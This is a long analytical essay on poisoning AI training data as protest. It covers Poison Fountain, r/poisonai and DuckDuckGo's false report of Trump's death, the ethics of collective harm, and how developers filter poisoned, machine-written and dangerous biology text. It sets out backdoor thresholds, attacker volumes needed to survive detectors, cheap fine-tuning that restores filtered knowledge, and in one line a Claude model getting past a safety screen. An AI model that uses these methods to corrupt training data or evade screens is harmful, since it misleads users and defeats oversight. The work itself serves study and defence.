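Protesters against AI started with images. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago presented in 2023, makes changes to a picture that people barely notice but that can teach an image generator wrong associations, such as linking the word "dog" to pictures of cats. Artists apply it to their own work before posting it. It affects only developers who train on the picture, so it works partly as a deterrent.

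Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, has a much broader target. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project asks website owners to feed AI companies' crawlers code containing deliberate errors. On its website, the project declares that machine intelligence threatens humanity and says it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Its members reportedly work for major American AI companies, but the only source for this is an anonymous person who spoke to The Register.

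Nobody has publicly shown that Poison Fountain has damaged a model. Supporters of poisoning often cite the finding that 250 documents are enough to poison a model, but that figure comes from testing a backdoor that makes models output gibberish. Faulty code has to compete with all the working code on the web, and developers can run code and discard what fails.

The best-known protest group is a Reddit community whose members post absurd false news for AI systems to pick up. One post announced that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, the aim is to show how readily AI models present untrue information as fact. The community began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). That article calls it r/poison, but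 the Reddit spokesperson it quotes and the other reports call it r/poisonai, which is almost certainly the right name.

### The president and the rabies

In June 2026, people who asked DuckDuckGo's search engine whether President Trump was dead got the answer that he had died of rabies on 7 June. The story came from the subreddit r/poisonai. In the original post, Vice President JD Vance, who had supposedly died two days earlier at the age of 205, infected Trump with a bite after Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said it would give him superpowers.

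No attentive reader would have believed this story, but the AI summary cited other sources instead of Reddit. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), it cited an article on a site called WKNA49, which had presented the story as news, and an unrelated ABC News report. The WKNA49 article removed the most obvious sign that the story was a joke, its origin on Reddit, and the real ABC link made the answer look better supported than it was.

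Some accounts leave open whether the posts had changed a model. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes the error to "poisoned training or input data", and AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's model had "absorbed" the story. The timing makes it very unlikely that a model was trained on the posts. The press reported the error on 25 June, less than three weeks after the supposed death. DuckDuckGo also relies on other companies' models, as Dellinger's *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (2026) explains. At least three of the models Dellinger lists (Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Small 3 and gpt-oss-120b) came out in 2025, before r/poisonai existed.

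DuckDuckGo's fix is also consistent with the rabies story coming from search results rather than from the models' training. The company said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" its summary feature, and it corrected the result without needing to retrain Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, which it could not have done. People who used the same models elsewhere, without those search results, would not have got the story.

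A later model might still train on r/poisonai's posts, since developers value Reddit's conversations. But a developer can exclude the whole community by name, though copies on other sites are harder to exclude. Daily news coverage of a living president would also contradict a false report of his death.

### Poisoning as protest

The protesters' most basic complaint is that AI companies took people's work without asking. T.J. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, argues that poisoning may be an answer to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users. This argument fits Nightshade well, because the artist changes only their own picture and a developer who doesn't use it isn't harmed. People who write on other people's websites also have a real grievance, because they can't block crawlers themselves. False news is harder to defend on these grounds, since it can mislead people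 who never took anything from its author.

Poison Fountain's members also say that they have no other leverage. They argue that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world, and that "what's left is weapons." Landymore replies that many groups are campaigning for strict regulation and that copyright lawsuits could seriously restrict scraping. Regulation and lawsuits are slow, but they target the companies' conduct and don't depend on misleading anyone.

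It is also doubtful whether poisoning would harm the companies that protesters are targeting. Large AI companies have clean text from earlier years and staff who filter new text. A university or start-up that relies on public datasets has fewer defences, so widespread poisoning could leave the biggest companies further ahead. The rabies case embarrassed DuckDuckGo, which had been attracting people who wanted to avoid AI in their searches, but did not harm the companies that made its models.

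Supporters hope that bad data will make AI too unreliable to use. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". The supporters' hope depends on users noticing the errors, but errors obvious enough to put people off are also the easiest for a company to find and fix. Subtle errors last longer, and people are more likely to believe them.

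Making a model less accurate does not necessarily make it safer, which is a problem for a project motivated by fear of machine intelligence. Training on insecure code led to emergent misalignment in Betley and colleagues' study, though the dose was far more concentrated than Poison Fountain is likely to achieve. If the project succeeded on a large scale, it might make models behave worse as well as making them less capable.

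Three researchers at Monash University make a more sympathetic argument in the Stuff article *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form* (2026). They suggest that poisoning could be a form of civil disobedience if governments allow AI companies to violate people's rights. They mention Rosa Parks and quote the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that breaking the law could help to stabilise a constitutional system. They think poisoning may break computer misuse laws in the US or the UK, though its legal status is unclear.

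Rawls described civil disobedience as a public act that appeals to other citizens' sense of justice. The posts on r/poisonai come fairly close to this, since anyone can read them and they are deliberately absurd. Reddit has taken no action against the community, which it regards as "clearly satire". Anonymous engineers who secretly corrupt training data fit Rawls's description much less well. Poisoning a model also differs from Rosa Parks's protest because she risked arrest herself, while most of the risk from poisoning falls on the model's users.

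The Monash researchers acknowledge that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. One of their historical examples is hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls during a labour dispute. A guest would taste the salt at once, but a person who asks a chatbot about a medicine may never find out that the answer was wrong.

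## Whether polluting training data is a collective harm

Poison Fountain's members and the people behind the Pravda network act on purpose, but most people who add bad text to the web have no such plan. A shop owner who publishes 50 chatbot-written product descriptions isn't thinking about training data, and neither is someone who repeats a rumour on a forum. If text like this makes AI models worse, the damage may be what philosophers call a collective harm, which many people cause together although no single act seems to matter.

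The argument has four premises:

1. Openly available text is a shared resource.
2. One person's bad text makes little or no difference to it.
3. Many people's bad text degrades it.
4. The cost falls on people who did not cause the damage.

### A pasture or a river

The best-known story about shared resources, which Hardin told in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), concerns a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds a cow keeps the whole gain, while all the herdsmen share the cost of the extra grazing. If the gain is 1, the total cost is c and there are N herdsmen, the one who adds a cow comes out ahead by

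1 − c/N

If every herdsman adds a cow, each ends up with 1 − c, where c is the total harm from one cow. With 100 herdsmen and c = 2, a herdsman gains 0.98 if only he adds a cow but loses 1 if they all do.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, found that people who share a resource often avoid overusing it. In laboratory experiments, strangers who couldn't talk to each other overused a shared resource, while groups that could talk and chose to set up their own fines got about 90% of the best possible result. Fisheries and irrigation systems that lasted for generations tended to have clear boundaries, rules made by their users, and penalties that started small. Wikipedia's editors similarly write the rules, check each other's changes and block persistent vandals. The web as a whole has no such system, so anyone can publish, and a spammer will never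 meet the people who use a model trained on the spam.

Ostrom also distinguished resources that people can use up, such as fish, from those they can't, such as knowledge. Training text belongs with knowledge, because OpenAI can train on a web page without leaving less of it for Google. Overgrazing is therefore a poor model for what happens to training data. In *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, Pollock accepts the comparison with traditional commons but argues that knowledge is fundamentally different.

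Pollution is a better analogy. Hardin described it as the tragedy of the commons in reverse, with people putting something harmful into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner discharges waste because cleaning it would cost more than the owner's share of the damage. Someone who publishes a chatbot's text without checking it is in a similar position, because checking takes time and the errors mostly harm other people.

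Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, apply this idea to AI. They count wikis, public code, forums and news sites as part of the digital commons. They warn that models add text to it much faster than people can, often with errors that are hard to spot. People may also contribute less if they ask a chatbot instead of visiting the sites it learned from.

The term "data pollution" originally referred to the harm that collecting personal data does to outsiders, as in Ben-Shahar's *Data Pollution* (2018). For example, users of the fitness app Strava shared maps of their workouts, and the combined map revealed secret American military sites. Ben-Shahar argues that lawsuits and contracts can't control such harm, because victims struggle to prove what caused it and are often not the people who agreed to share the data. The same is true of training text. For example,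 a patient misled by a chatbot about a medicine could hardly find out which web pages were responsible.

Ben-Shahar's remedies apply less well to training data. He considers limits and taxes on data collection, and liability for leaks, all aimed at companies with databases. Anyone who writes online can pollute training text, so a limit or a tax would restrict ordinary speech.

Polluting training data also differs from polluting a river because older copies of the web are preserved. Common Crawl has been storing web pages since 2008, and nothing published now can change the old copies. The pollution mainly affects newer text, which developers need to teach models about recent events and current language.

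### How the damage grows

The experiments in earlier sections show several relationships between the amount of bad text and the harm it does:

| How harm grows | Example | Effect of one more bad document |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | Random strings, in a large enough model | None that anyone has measured |
| With the share | Falsehoods on a well-covered subject | A slightly higher chance of a false answer |
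| Faster than the share | Synthetic data in Dohmatob and colleagues' linear model | Almost none at first, more as others add theirs |
| Past a fixed count | Gibberish backdoors from about 250 documents | Usually none, unless it completes the set |
| Over generations | Models trained only on earlier models' output | A small loss that later models inherit |

The idea that single contributions don't matter is least convincing when a model has many users. Take the earlier example of a model that copies frequencies and has learned from 250 false pages and 10,000 true ones. It gives the false answer 2.4% of the time. One more false page raises that figure by about 0.01 percentage points, which no user could notice. But if a million people ask the question, about 95 more get a false answer.

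Real chatbots don't give each answer exactly as often as it appears in their training data. If a chatbot always gave its most probable answer, false pages would have no effect until they outnumbered the true ones, and then everyone who asked would get the false answer. The effect of one page therefore depends partly on how the developer has configured the way the chatbot selects words.

One person can make a large difference on subjects that few pages cover. In the frequency-copying model, if the only page about a village is false, adding one accurate page could cut the rate of false answers from 100% to 50%. This is an argument against the second premise and a reason to write good pages about obscure subjects.

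The clearest collective effect is in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula. Error can't fall below p²c², where p is the synthetic share of the data and c² measures how wrong the synthetic source is. Suppose 25 content farms (businesses that mass-produce web pages) each supply 1% of a training set. Any one of them alone would create an error floor of 0.0001 × c², so their separate effects add up to 0.0025 × c². Together they supply 25% of the data and create a floor of 0.0625 × c², which is 25 times that sum.

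This happens only if they all make the same mistakes. In a linear model, the total bias is

p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p₂₅e₂₅

where each e is one source's error, which has a direction as well as a size. Errors in the same direction reinforce one another. If the directions are unrelated, the floor stays at about 0.0025 × c². Careless people make all sorts of mistakes, but thousands of websites use the same few chatbots and may repeat the same ones. A page of machine-written text could therefore do more damage than an equally inaccurate page by a person.

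Successive generations of models can get worse even if every machine-written page they train on is accurate, because the harm comes from the rare facts those pages leave out. Developers can largely prevent this by keeping their older data, so they bear more responsibility for it than the people who post the text.

### Two hundred thousand comments

A calculation shows why the gibberish backdoor is a poor example of collective harm, even though it may seem that many small contributions could add up to the 250 documents that created it.

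Suppose 1,000 people each try to leave one comment on a random crawled page. At the 0.13% inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues estimated, an average of 1.3 comments would reach the training set, with a 27% chance that none would. With 200,000 people, the average would be 260.

That is just over 250, but the 250 documents in the experiment all taught the model the same response to the same trigger. Comments from 200,000 people who post whatever they like share no such pattern, and no amount of unrelated junk creates a backdoor. A backdoor needs either coordination or one person with a lot of text. In both cases somebody intended the result, so we don't need a theory of collective harm to explain who is to blame.

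### Whether one contribution counts

Suppose the 200,000 people did coordinate, and that 250 short matching comments were enough to poison a model, which nobody has shown. Each participant could still say that the poisoning would have happened without them.

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) answers this excuse with the example of a butcher who orders 25 more chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so on average buying one chicken causes one more chicken to suffer.

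The same reasoning applies to the comments. If each attempt succeeds independently, the campaign has about a 74% chance of getting at least 250 comments into the training set. The chance that any one person's comment makes the difference is about 1 in 39,000. This is a small chance of causing the whole harm, but it is about five times as large as an equal share of the harm among 200,000 people.

Kagan allows an exception for people who know the threshold cannot realistically be reached. If only 1,000 people take part, the chance of getting 250 comments into the training set is practically zero, and so is the expected harm from each comment.

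A harder problem arises when every contribution has some effect but none is noticeable. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a torture machine in which each of a thousand people controls a switch. Each switch raises the current too little for the victim to feel, but together they cause agony. Parfit thought an act could be wrong because of its imperceptible effects. Kagan doubts that pain can increase imperceptibly, and argues that such a case is impossible. The victim reports no pain when all the switches are off and severe pain when they are all on, so at least one switch must change the report and therefore make a difference the victim can feel.

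In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that a small change in the cause of a harm must change the harm itself. One more car journey might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without making the effects of sea-level rise any worse.

This dispute matters less for language models than for cases about pain. A false page in the training data slightly changes the probability that a model will give a false answer, and each false answer is a separate event that affects a particular person. The page may therefore create a tiny chance of an obvious harm to someone, rather than an imperceptible harm to everyone. Kagan's method can handle such a risk, at least when the model samples its answers according to their probabilities.

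An act can also make no difference because, as *Inefficacy, pre-emption and structural injustice* (2023) points out, somebody else might do much the same thing if one person didn't. This is realistic for web spam, where a competitor will probably publish a page for a popular search if one content farm doesn't. A developer who trains on a fixed amount of text may also replace a missing page with another of about the same quality.

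Nefsky raises a further problem for reasoning from expected harm. She compares Ms. Lavish, who often drives her large car for fun, with Ms. Green, who rarely drives but sometimes drives an hour to go hiking. If a trip by Ms. Lavish produces the same emissions as a trip by Ms. Green, the two trips have the same expected harm. That harm is either too small to make any of Ms. Lavish's trips wrong or large enough to make Ms. Green's wrong too.

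The same difficulty arises in comparing a content farm that publishes 10,000 unchecked pages with a nurse who uses a chatbot to draft one blog post. The expected harm per page may be equal, yet it seems excessive to say that the nurse did something wrong. Nefsky argues for an imperfect duty, which leaves people some choice about when and how to act on it. The nurse could easily satisfy such a duty, while the content farm makes no attempt to.

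Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that a rule against taking part in something harmful, whatever difference one makes, can't be the whole answer. She uses another of Parfit's examples, in which 10,000 people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 thirsty men in the desert. Telling someone to "do your part" makes sense only if their pint could help. Otherwise, adding it would be no better than holding up a banner in support. Nefsky thinks an act can help to bring about a result without deciding whether it happens.

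Whether someone who pollutes training data contributes to a collective harm depends on how the data affects the model. Someone who posts random strings helps pollute the web in a loose sense, but the evidence suggests that the strings do little to make a large model worse. The case against repeating a common falsehood is stronger, because each copy adds to the same error.

### Who pays

Many people who use AI models also publish AI-written text, so some of the people harmed by polluted training data also help pollute it. But some groups suffer far more of the harm than they cause.

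Greenlandic has fewer than 60,000 speakers. When Kenneth Wehr began managing the Greenlandic Wikipedia, it had about 1,500 articles, nearly all by people who didn't speak the language. Many had used machine translation. Wehr deleted most of the articles and later asked Wikipedia to close the edition, which it agreed to do in 2025. A thousand bad articles would be about 0.014% of the English Wikipedia's seven million, but two thirds of the Greenlandic edition's 1,500. Developers have little other text in such languages, so translation software may learn from bad articles and then produce more of them. Greenlandic speakers then get worse tools, largely because of articles written by outsiders.

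Machine-written text causes a different problem for researchers who study how people use language. Robyn Speer maintained wordfreq, a dataset showing how often people use particular words in more than 40 languages. Speer stopped updating it in 2024, explaining that generative AI had polluted the data. Even an accurate, well-written page pollutes a record of human usage if a person didn't write it, though a model developer might be glad to train on the same page.

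Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, are most concerned that new AI companies will be at a disadvantage. Firms that collected their data before 2022 have text that is almost free of machine writing, while newcomers have to train on a more contaminated web. The paper compares the old text to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which manufacturers of sensitive instruments value because it contains less radioactive material. Established companies also have millions of users whose ratings help improve their models, and a newcomer can't attract that many users without a good model.

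The comparison with steel overstates the shortage of public text, since anyone can download Common Crawl's old releases, and copying them doesn't use them up. But newcomers can't get private material, such as emails and messages from before 2022. Established companies also need recent text, and they collect it from the same polluted web as newcomers.

### Legal claims to clean data

Burden and colleagues find no existing law that would reliably give a newcomer access to old data. The EU's AI Act sets data quality standards for developers, but not for the companies that hold the data. Under EU competition law, a newcomer would usually have to show that the holder dominates a market and has abused this position by refusing access without good reason. The holder could cite copyright, trade secrets or privacy as reasons. Such cases take years, and few start-ups can wait that long. Germany added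 a rule for claims to data in 2021, but it has yet to prove effective.

The authors therefore suggest an international system in which a trusted organisation holds uncontaminated datasets and charges developers for access. Fees would depend on commercial use, non-commercial researchers might pay nothing, and some of the money could go to the data's main contributors. Existing treaties on plant genetic resources have similar benefit-sharing arrangements.

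They justify this as a precaution, since they accept that nobody knows how badly contamination will affect future models. That is reasonable for public archives, which are cheap to preserve, but it is a weak reason to make companies share private messages, which would certainly reduce privacy for an uncertain benefit. They also suggest letting developers train on sensitive data without receiving a copy, but the model might still memorise some of it.

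### Extraction and closure

A rival view is that pollution threatens the data commons less than companies taking data from it and site owners then restricting access. Concern about such restrictions predates chatbots. In *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, Hess and Ostrom (2003) described the growing enclosure of information that had been open to all.

Huang and Siddarth complain of extraction, because much of a model's value comes from text that the public wrote, but most of the profit may go to the company that trained it. Training doesn't use the text up, but writers who feel exploited may stop sharing their work.

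Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, in *Consent in Crisis* (2024), measured how far site owners had gone in closing the web to AI. They examined 14,000 web domains that had supplied text for three public training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and checked how each site's rules had changed. These are the shares of tokens from sites whose robots.txt file fully blocked at least one major AI developer or web archive:

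| Source of the text | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | About 1% | 5% to 7% |
| Largest sites | Under 3% | 20% to 33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | Nearly 45% |

Terms of service were stricter, restricting crawling for 45% of the tokens in C4. Longpre and colleagues projected that robots.txt would restrict another 2% to 4% of all tokens by April 2025.

These figures are higher than the amount of text that any one developer would lose, because a site counts as closed even if it blocks only one of the organisations. Among the largest sites in C4, those blocking OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl and 4.1% for Meta. A robots.txt file is also a request that the law doesn't enforce, and most crawlers ignore terms of service. The restrictions don't affect copies that developers already have.

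Still, closing off data hurts people who did nothing to provoke it. A large company can pay a publisher for access, but a university that relies on Common Crawl loses every site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler. Speer ended wordfreq partly because of pollution, but also because Twitter and Reddit had stopped providing their data freely.

Owners who withdraw good text can also make pollution worse, even if no one adds bad text. Suppose 10% of a collection is bad, and the owners of a third of the good text withdraw it. The bad share rises to 10/70, or about 14%. If the bad text all contains the same errors, the error floor in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula doubles.

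There is no common measure for comparing the overall damage from pollution and closure. Closure may well be the bigger problem for questions about recent or local events, because chatbots seem to do worst when they can't find a reliable source. Pollution is the bigger problem for Greenlandic, which had little text to withdraw.

Closure also fits the four premises well. One newspaper that blocks crawlers removes a negligible part of the web, but when thousands do it, researchers and readers lose a great deal. The newspaper has a much better excuse than a spammer, because it is protecting its work from companies that took it without paying. If those companies paid publishers to reopen their sites to everyone, the polluted share of the web would fall, and no one would need to identify the polluters.

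## Filtering training data

Developers can't stop people from publishing bad text, but they can choose what to train on. They filter data for three main reasons. The first is to make the model more capable, since it may learn more from good explanations than from spam. The second is to keep it from abusing or deceiving people. The third is security, which includes keeping out poisoned documents and keeping dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it. A filter that helps with one of these goals can have no effect on another, or hinder it.

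### How filters choose

Rule-based filters need the least computation because they only count things. The common-word rule that Mohri and colleagues tested checks for words such as "the", "of" and "with", which a list of product codes would lack. Their repetition rule counts repeated lines, paragraphs and short phrases. *From Data to Device* (2026), a paper on a small German language model, describes a rule that rejects a page if swear words make up too large a share of it, so a long article that quotes one insult would pass.

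Language filters use a small classifier to estimate the probability that a page is in the right language. Graf and colleagues required a probability of at least 65% for English. Deduplication works against mass-produced copies but not varied text. It did not change how many of Graf and colleagues' planted comments survived.

Quality classifiers learn from examples, so their standard of quality depends on who chose the examples. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of French and English models, describes a classifier that learned to give high scores to machine-written instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum devoted to simple explanations. Another classifier learned from ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and depth. The choice of examples can also affect how many leaked test questions get into the training data, and these questions would make a model look more capable than it is.

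Harm classifiers work the same way but learn to recognise dangerous or abusive text. Some developers do not use a separate classifier for each type of harm. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit material, and postponing filters for individual harms until future models.

### Searching for 250 pages in a billion

Filtering is much harder when the unwanted text is very rare. Suppose that 250 of a billion pages are poisoned, and that a detector catches 99% of poisoned pages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones:

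poisoned pages caught = 0.99 × 250 ≈ 248

clean pages flagged = 0.01 × 999,999,750 ≈ 10 million

Only about one in 40,000 flagged pages is poisoned. One person spending a minute on each flagged page would need more than 80 working years to check them all.

The developer could delete everything the detector flags. That would remove 1% of the clean pages, far less than other filters discard. It would leave two or three poisoned pages, far fewer than the gibberish backdoor needed. An attacker who expected this would have to get about 25,000 pages into the collection for 250 to remain. The detector would be a useful defence, even though the developer couldn't easily find out whether anyone had attacked.

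With a second detector that had the same error rates, only about 100,000 clean pages would be flagged by both, but only if the two made unrelated mistakes. A 99% catch rate is also optimistic, because the developer doesn't know which trigger to look for and a persistent attacker may get past the detector, as a Claude model got past a safety screen like Anthropic's own.

### Removing dangerous biology

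Dangerous knowledge is easier to filter than a secret trigger, because the developer knows roughly what to look for. The most thorough public test of this filtering is *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. It focuses on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Once copies exist, the developer can't withdraw them or monitor their use.

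The team tried to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. They had a Llama model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, then flagged every training document containing at least two of the terms. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

The researchers tried two versions of the filter on the last 50 billion tokens of training, which contained more instructional and specialist text. The strict version again removed every document with the key terms, which was 9.4% of the total. The milder version first ran those documents through a classifier fine-tuned on nearly 200,000 labelled documents. Almost half were classified as harmless and kept, so only 5.0% of all documents were removed.

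The models had 6.9 billion weights, and the team trained each from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard four-option test of this knowledge, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than guessing. In the multiple-choice version, filtering lowered scores less than circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful subjects. Filtering did not lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense or reading.

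Filtering had a clearer advantage when the team tried to restore the knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had removed, and the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of it as models with post-training safeguards did. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

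Still, 305 million tokens is not a large amount. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same experiment as showing recovery within that number of tokens, and put the cost of one such fine-tuning run at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues had already argued that suitable text may be harder to get than computing power. The documents and tests they used had cost their makers more than $200,000.

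Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. The team had a Claude model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the filtered models each question together with the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model. They could use facts they hadn't learned in training, so a search tool could supply what the filter had removed. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the supplied text in this way, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The added danger may be modest, since a person who can search for the abstract can also read it without a model.

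The team also tried adding machine-written documents full of false biology. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning filtered models on these documents often raised their scores on the dangerous questions.

### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did a similar experiment at Anthropic. They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and drew on a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents. Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the share of the model's advantage over guessing that disappeared was

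(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

The advantage was small to begin with, so this is weak evidence about a model with a lot of knowledge of weapons. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly, but stricter filtering began to reduce knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. The team didn't test whether fine-tuning would undo the effect.

Their comparison of classifiers had an awkward result. They used machine-written test documents and the standard score

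F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged documents that are harmful and R is the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written rules, scored 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so in one experiment the team used it only to recheck what the smaller model had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained without any filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the invented ones, in which case a high F1 on invented examples is weak evidence that a filter works.

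Other companies disclose less. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biology from the pretraining data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, called the large companies "incredibly secretive" about this work.

### Filtering words instead of pages

Removing a whole page because of one bad paragraph also discards the good text around it. Keeping the page leaves the bad paragraph in the training data, and short passages can affect what a model learns. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

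Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked medical words and phrases, and the training software replaced them with a placeholder. The resulting model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods brought scores on two medical exams close to guessing, and token filtering only slightly reduced knowledge of biology. The effect of filtering grew with model size.

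Restoring the missing knowledge can still be cheap. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. These are their results for models with about 1 billion weights:

| Protection | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Removing medical documents | 0.10 million |
| Removing documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million |
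| Removing medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents and suppressing the subject during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The last method adds a step after every 50 steps of pretraining to make the model worse at predicting medical text. It is 20 times as durable as filtering alone, but 2.09 million tokens is still less text than 20 novels. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because those models were larger and had to answer specialist questions. A model can probably learn to predict the wording of medical papers long before it can answer such questions.

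Maiwald and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their other predictions. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins reversed the effect for less than $80, even in the largest model, which has 3 billion weights. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so O'Brien and colleagues' hope that suitable data will be hard to get doesn't apply here.

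### Detecting machine-written text

Developers who worry about model collapse may want to remove machine-written pages. Most detectors either flag text to which a language model assigns unusually high probability, or are trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Machine text is common, so false positives make up a smaller share of the flagged pages than they would if it were rare.

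*Humanized but Still True?* (2026) reports that two detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, catch 91% to 94% of text straight from a model while wrongly flagging 1% of human text. If 24% of web pages contain machine text, as Visokay and colleagues estimate, about 97% of the pages they flag would contain it. But the detectors catch only 15% to 31% of human text that a model has rewritten.

In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, the error floor depends on the square of the synthetic share, so catching 92% of the machine text would lower the floor more than 90-fold, while catching 25% would lower it by only about a third. But rewritten human text may do less harm, because a person supplied the content.

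Paraphrasing doesn't always hide machine text. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), light rewriting by a small model made ChatGPT's answers easier to detect, while heavier rewriting pushed many towards uncertain scores. *ARB* (2026) cites an experiment in which detectors lost 12 to 13 points of accuracy on translated, summarised or paraphrased text. Paraphrasing every document before checking it made detection worse in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), where the chance that a detector ranked a machine text above a human one fell from 95% to 81%.

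False alarms can be severe for people writing in a second language. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which one detector flagged nearly 98% of English essays by Chinese students. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 detectors on academic texts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and on versions that professional editors had corrected. Every flag was therefore a mistake. These are six of the results:

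| Detector | Original texts flagged | Edited texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Park and colleagues used the detectors with their standard settings, so recalibration might prevent many of these errors. They also had no comparable texts by native speakers, so the detectors may be bad at academic prose in general.

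Turnitin, which sells detection software, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Half of Park and colleagues' documents had at least 950 words, so short texts can't explain most of their false alarms. The bias also varies by language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers of Czech wrote less predictably than native speakers, the opposite of the earlier finding for English.

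Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score whole batches of documents instead, so that mistakes about single documents can average out. Their software measures the variety of a batch's vocabulary, how quickly rare phrases run out, and how far three small language models disagree about the text. It then calculates the batch's distance from text known to predate chatbots:

s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

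Here f holds the three measurements, μ holds their averages in the older text, and Σ records how they normally vary together.

The evidence for this method is thin. In the main test, the contamination was repetitive sentences written by hand, and vocabulary alone tracked the amount of contamination better than the combined score did (a correlation of 0.97 against 0.93). Myakala and colleagues did not compare the score with existing detectors, or test it on paraphrased text or non-native writing. When they removed the most suspicious batches and fine-tuned a small model on the rest, the model's recall of eight invented facts did not improve. Recall got worse when they removed 75% of the batches, because this also removed some of the facts.

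### Good text that filters remove

A low average error rate can hide a large loss for a small group. Suppose 1% of clean pages are in a minority dialect, and a filter wrongly removes 40% of those pages but only 0.6% of the others. The filter removes only about 1% of clean pages overall, but people who speak the dialect get a model that has had less chance to learn it.

O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies that found cultural biases in the moderation of training data. Filtering by word lists is a likely cause, because an insult in one community can be an ordinary word in another. A language classifier may also rate text in a dialect as less likely to be English.

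Filtering by word list can also remove discussion of harm, because a racist post and a victim's account of it can contain the same words. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed documents that the classifier would have cleared, probably including ordinary material on medicine and public health.

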